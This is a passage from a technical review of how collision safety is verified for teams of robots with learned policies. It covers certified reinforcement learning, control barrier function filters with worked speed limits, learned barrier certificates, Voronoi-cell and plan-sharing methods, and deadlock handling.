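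Curcio and colleagues tested the method on cartpole and on a single quadrotor drone. For each, they started from a region in which a conventional controller is provably safe under a simplified model of the motion, then enlarged the region in stages, retraining and retesting the network each time. The final region was 6 times the size of the original for cartpole and 224 times for the drone. Policies trained with standard reinforcement learning failed the test even in the original regions. In real flights, the version trained with noise on its observations and commands followed its route most accurately, even with a large fan blowing at the drone.

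This guarantee covers random disturbances, not an attacker who picks the worst one. Like a smoothing certificate for a whole episode, it holds only if the simulator is accurate. If each run were one encounter, the guarantee would allow about five failures in 500 encounters.

Some authors use "verification" for even weaker checks. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) scores recorded runs of a policy against rules about its behaviour over time, such as how smoothly it turns. The paper does not establish whether the runs include rare but dangerous situations.

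### Verifying a team in flight

No later work appears to have proved that a team of robots with learned avoidance policies cannot collide. Manganaris and colleagues say that formal methods have been explored far less for multi-agent policies than for single-agent ones. One approach they mention gives each robot a contract, which states what the robot guarantees about its own behaviour and what it assumes about the others. For example, each robot could guarantee never to exceed 1 metre per second, and the proofs for its neighbours could rely on that. They report that nobody has yet applied such contracts to learned policies at a practical scale.

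Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, used eight real drones to test a method that does not analyse the policy. Every half second, each drone computes a box containing the positions it could reach in the next 4 seconds, allowing for GPS error, and broadcasts it by radio. A drone brakes if its box overlaps one it has received. In outdoor flights, the researchers sent the drones towards the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

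About 40% of the messages were lost. If losses are independent, the probability that at least one of five consecutive messages arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But radio interference can block several messages in a row, which would make the true probability lower.

Because the boxes depend only on a drone's measured motion, the method would work with any policy, including a learned one. But it predicts each drone's path from its current velocity, so a drone that turns sharply could leave its box before the others receive a new one. Each box covers the whole 4 seconds, including the moments between time steps, so at the top speed of 10 metres per second it is at least 40 metres long. Two drones would brake even if they were going to cross the same point 3 seconds apart.

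## Can a safety filter around the policy supply the missing guarantee?

A safety filter is a separate module that tests each command from the learned policy against a safety condition and replaces any command that fails with a similar one. The proof then concerns the filter and the robots' motion, so it does not require analysing the policy's network.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Most such filters use a control barrier function, which assigns a number h to every state. The number is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For two robots whose centres are g metres apart and must stay at least D apart, the simplest choice is h = g − D. The filter permits only actions for which

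dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The gap h can then shrink only in proportion to its own size. After t seconds it is still at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never reaches zero.

Suppose that the robots can set their velocities directly, with D = 0.6 metres and α = 1 per second. At a distance of 1.6 metres, they may approach each other at up to 1 metre per second. They can split this limit without a central planner, so that each moves towards the other at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The filter solves

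minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to (speed towards the other robot) ≤ ½α(g − D),

where u is the velocity it sends to the motors. If the policy commands 1 metre per second straight at the neighbour, the filter halves the speed. If the policy commands the same speed at 60 degrees to that line, only 0.5 metres per second of it is towards the neighbour, and the filter changes nothing. Each further neighbour adds one constraint. The rule that stalled Grover and colleagues' robots follows from the same condition with h = g² − D².

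A robot that needs time to brake also needs a barrier that includes speed. If both robots can decelerate at a metres per second squared, one option is

h = √( 4a(g − D) ) − (speed of approach).

With a = 1 and a gap of 1 metre, the robots may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second, the highest speed from which they can still stop in time. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) derived barriers for teams whose robots have different acceleration limits and tested them on four real robots.

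Barrier filters can also be used with learned policies. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) searches a trained policy for ranges of inputs in which it tends to act unsafely. A filter then keeps a single robot away from those situations as well as from obstacles. The paper reports no safety violations in deployment, but because the search is probabilistic, it could miss an unsafe range.

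### Allowing for position error

These conditions use the true distance, which the robot doesn't have. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the condition so that it holds for every state within a known error of the estimate. For the two robots that set their velocities directly, each robot's limit becomes

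(speed towards the measured position) + ε‖u‖/D ≤ ½α(ĝ − ε − D).

Here ĝ is the measured distance and ε is the largest possible error in the neighbour's relative position. The right-hand side allows for the neighbour being ε closer than it appears. The term with the robot's total speed ‖u‖ allows for the neighbour being in a slightly different direction than measured, since motion that seems sideways may then be partly towards the neighbour.

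With ε = 0.1 metres and a measured distance of 1.6 metres, each robot's speed limit for driving straight at the other falls from 0.5 to 0.39 metres per second. At a measured distance of 0.7 metres, each robot can only stop or back away.

Each robot's limit holds for every neighbour position within that robot's own error, so the two robots' errors don't have to match. In the first section's corridor example, the robots moved to the same side because one had misread the other's position. With these limits, they would stop instead of colliding.

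The extra margin takes up space, as it does with a certified policy, so two robots may be unable to pass each other in a narrow corridor even when their readings are accurate. The filter also relies on the robot's sensors, so it has no constraint for a neighbour they miss altogether.

Dean and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Segway. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, 2021) then used it on a real Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. However, *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most modified barrier conditions still assume access to the true state.

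### Barriers learned from samples

Finding a valid barrier by hand is difficult when the robots' motion is complicated or many neighbours are close. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, instead trained a network to compute h, together with a policy that satisfies the barrier condition. The training loss penalises three kinds of violation:

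- h is negative at a starting state.
- h is zero or positive in a dangerous state.
- h is zero or positive, but falls faster than the condition allows.

They proved that a team is safe if every agent starts with h ≥ 0 and none of these violations occurs anywhere. Each agent needs only its own state and its observations of its neighbours. The method was trained with 8 agents and kept collision rates low with up to 1,024.

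The proof requires the conditions to hold in every state, but training checks only a sample. If an engineer tests 10,000 random states and finds no violation, we can be 95% confident that violations occur in less than 0.03% of states drawn the same way. A thousand robots that each act 33 times per second pass through about two million states a minute, so even that rate would allow about 600 violations a minute. Not every violation leads to a collision, but a single violation invalidates the proof. The robots may also visit states that the training sample didn't represent.

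Qin and colleagues say that, for this reason, they cannot guarantee complete safety. Their safety rate also measures the average share of time that agents spend at a safe distance, so a team in which every agent collides briefly can still have a rate of 99%.

In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) extended the theory by proving that one valid barrier protects a team of any size if a neighbour's influence on it fades smoothly to zero at the edge of the sensing range. This fading keeps h from jumping when neighbours come and go. They also trained the policy to imitate the filter's corrected actions, so the robots don't have to solve a joint optimisation problem while moving.

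The trained network had a safety rate above 80% with more than 1,000 simulated agents. Six real drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision, which puts the collision probability below about 9% per trial with 95% confidence. A laptop computed the drones' commands from their position estimates. Zhang, So and colleagues say that formally verifying the learned networks is "difficult, if not impossible", so the theorem has not been shown to apply to these networks.

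### A learned barrier with a proof

Such proofs now exist for small systems with one agent. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) trains a network V whose value is low at the starting states and high in the unsafe ones. V must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches its goal. The agent can then never enter an unsafe state, and it must eventually reach the goal because V cannot fall forever.

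A robust certificate requires this decrease for every next state within δ of the predicted one. The network is trained on sampled states, and an exact solver, Marabou, then searches the whole state space for violations. Any violation is added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the solver proves that none is left or 12 hours have passed.

The largest certified disturbance was 0.0084 for a pendulum and 0.0172 for a simulated docking task, compared with 0.0015 and 0.0094 after ordinary training. The docking policy had only two hidden layers of 20 units.

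These disturbances change where the agent ends up, while the policy still receives the true state. Wang, Wu and Singh leave observation errors to future work, but a bound on the policy's output could help handle them. Suppose bound propagation shows that a 1 cm observation error changes a robot's speed by at most 0.05 metres per second. Over a time step of 0.1 seconds, its next position changes by at most 0.5 cm. A certificate that tolerates a disturbance of that size would also cover the observation error, if nothing else disturbed the motion.

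### Filtered reinforcement learning for drones

*Decentralized, Safe, Multi-agent Motion Planning for Drones Under Uncertainty* (Vinod, Safaoui and colleagues, 2024) puts a filter around policies that were each trained to fly one drone to a goal past fixed obstacles, but not to avoid other drones. In use, each drone simulates its policy a few steps ahead, and the filter finds the closest plan that meets the safety constraints.

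The constraints rely on Voronoi cells. A drone's Voronoi cell contains every point that is nearer to it than to any other drone, so drones that stay in their own cells cannot meet. The filter shrinks each cell to allow for the drones' size and for uncertainty in their positions and motion. It assumes that the errors average zero and have a known covariance, but they can otherwise follow any distribution. To keep the probability of crossing a boundary below δ, the margin must be

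σ · √( (1 − δ)/δ ),

where σ is the standard deviation towards the boundary. With δ = 0.1, the margin is 3σ, compared with 1.28σ if the errors were known to be Gaussian. With δ = 0.001, it would be almost 32σ.

The risk limit in the tests was 0.1 for each constraint at each time step. Six drones form 15 pairs and fly for hundreds of steps, so this limit doesn't usefully bound the probability of a collision during a flight. The filter also requires every plan to end with the drone at rest, which guarantees that the drones' average paths, but not their actual paths, stay free of collisions after the plan ends.

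With the decentralised filter, six real drones reached their goals in a 3 by 3 metre space with seven obstacles. They took 39 seconds, compared with 24.4 seconds for an earlier version with a central filter. The decentralised filter needed 0.017 seconds of computation per drone per step. Vinod and colleagues also ran 500 simulations with non-Gaussian errors.

| Method | Success | Timed out | Collision |
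|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed filter | 86.2% | 3.0% | 10.8% |
| Same cells, margin for Gaussian errors | 49.8% | 0% | 50.2% |
| Same cells, no margin | 13.6% | 0% | 86.4% |
| ORCA with radii enlarged by 40% | 76.0% | 0.8% | 23.2% |

The filter kept the drones much safer than the alternatives did, but about one run in nine still ended in a collision. It depends on linear equations of motion and on information from the other drones. When drones could communicate only within 0.2 metres, no run was safe, while a range of 0.5 metres worked about as well as an unlimited one. The filter's error model assumes that errors are independent from one step to the next, so it doesn't cover a constant calibration error or an attacker.

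### Plans that fit within radio range

*R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) guarantees safety for all future time by giving every vehicle a plan it can follow indefinitely. The plan starts along a route to the goal and ends with a backup manoeuvre, such as circling in one place. A vehicle adopts a new plan only if that plan stays clear of its neighbours' current plans. Otherwise it keeps its old plan, which is still safe.

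Vehicles can check only the plans they receive by radio, so the method limits how far each plan may extend:

R_comm = 3R_plan + δ,

where R_comm is the radio range, R_plan is the greatest distance a plan may go from its starting point, and δ is now the smallest distance allowed between vehicles. A neighbour may already be R_plan away from where its plan started and may later cross to the opposite side of that circle, up to 2R_plan from its present position. The new plan can extend another R_plan towards it. Any vehicle that could conflict with the new plan is therefore within radio range. With R_comm = 16 and δ = 0.5, plans can extend about 5.2 units.

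The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly, that neighbours never change plans at the same moment, and that every vehicle follows the rules. It also assumes exact positions, known obstacles and an accurate model of the vehicles' motion. If errors could take a vehicle at most e from its plan, keeping plans δ + 2e apart would still keep the vehicles at least δ apart, but the radio range would also need an allowance for these errors.

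Vielmetti and colleagues simulated 8 to 128 vehicles that moved at constant speed and had a limited turning rate, running each scenario five times. No vehicle came too close to another. All vehicles arrived except in the 128-vehicle scenario, where 97% did and the rest blocked one another. A conventional planner chose the routes, but a learned policy could take its place because the safety check doesn't depend on how the vehicle found its route.

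Other methods do not require agents to exchange plans. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) guarantees collision avoidance using only observations of the other agents' states, but the basic guarantee again depends on having those observations.

### Filters compared with certified policies

The table compares these filters with CARRL, which chooses the action with the highest guaranteed lower bound on its estimated value.

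| | CARRL | Barrier filter with an error limit | Vinod and colleagues' filter | R3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of motion | Not needed | Needed | Needed, must be linear | Needed |
| Observation errors covered | Any within ε | Any within ε | Random, with zero mean and known covariance | None |
| Other robots | Typical behaviour learned in training | Must do their share of the avoiding | Must stay in their own cells and share information | Must follow the rules and share plans |
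| Guarantee | Bound on the estimated value of one action | No collision while a permitted action exists | Limited risk per constraint and step | No collision at any time |
| If no new safe action exists | Takes the action with the best bound | Relaxes the condition or brakes | Relaxes later steps first | Keeps the old plan |

Because a filter includes a model of motion, it can make the fourth claim in the first section's table, that no collision will occur.

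A filter doesn't make the policy itself robust. If an attacker keeps misleading the policy, the robot may never reach its goal, even if the filter prevents every collision.

### When no permitted action exists

Suppose a robot has a wall behind it and a neighbour drives at it at 1 metre per second. With a gap of 0.5 metres and α = 1, the barrier condition limits the closing speed to 0.5 metres per second, so the robot would have to back away at at least 0.5 metres per second. The wall prevents this, so no action satisfies the condition.

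Filters commonly handle such cases with a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the condition for a large penalty. The robot then always receives a command, but the original proof no longer covers that command. Another option is for the robot to brake as hard as possible whenever it has no permitted action. Zhang, So and colleagues tested this rule with a hand-made barrier. Almost all agents stayed safe, but few reached their goals. They suspect that the remaining violations occurred because the proof assumes continuous control, while the simulated robots acted in time steps.

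A filter's protection also depends on which alternative commands it can try. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, tested on real robots, that uses lidar to check whether a robot's next command would take it to an unsafe position. If it would, the filter tries other turning speeds at the policy's forward speed or at 80% of it, but it doesn't try stopping. The check uses the current lidar scan, so it doesn't predict where a moving neighbour will be.

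Robots can also deadlock even when each still has a safe action, because standing still usually counts as safe. Grover and colleagues showed that this happens on the boundary of the safe set, where the pull towards each robot's goal balances the push from the safety constraints. They developed a decentralised procedure that provably gets the robots out of deadlock and on to their goals.

In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) specify within the filter how much each robot yields to the others, and derive conditions that rule out deadlock. They also prove a limit on how far the slack variable can relax the barrier condition, and enlarge the safety margin to compensate. A higher penalty on slack reduces the extra margin needed but cannot eliminate it, because the robots have limited braking capacity.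 They have so far tested the method only in simulation.
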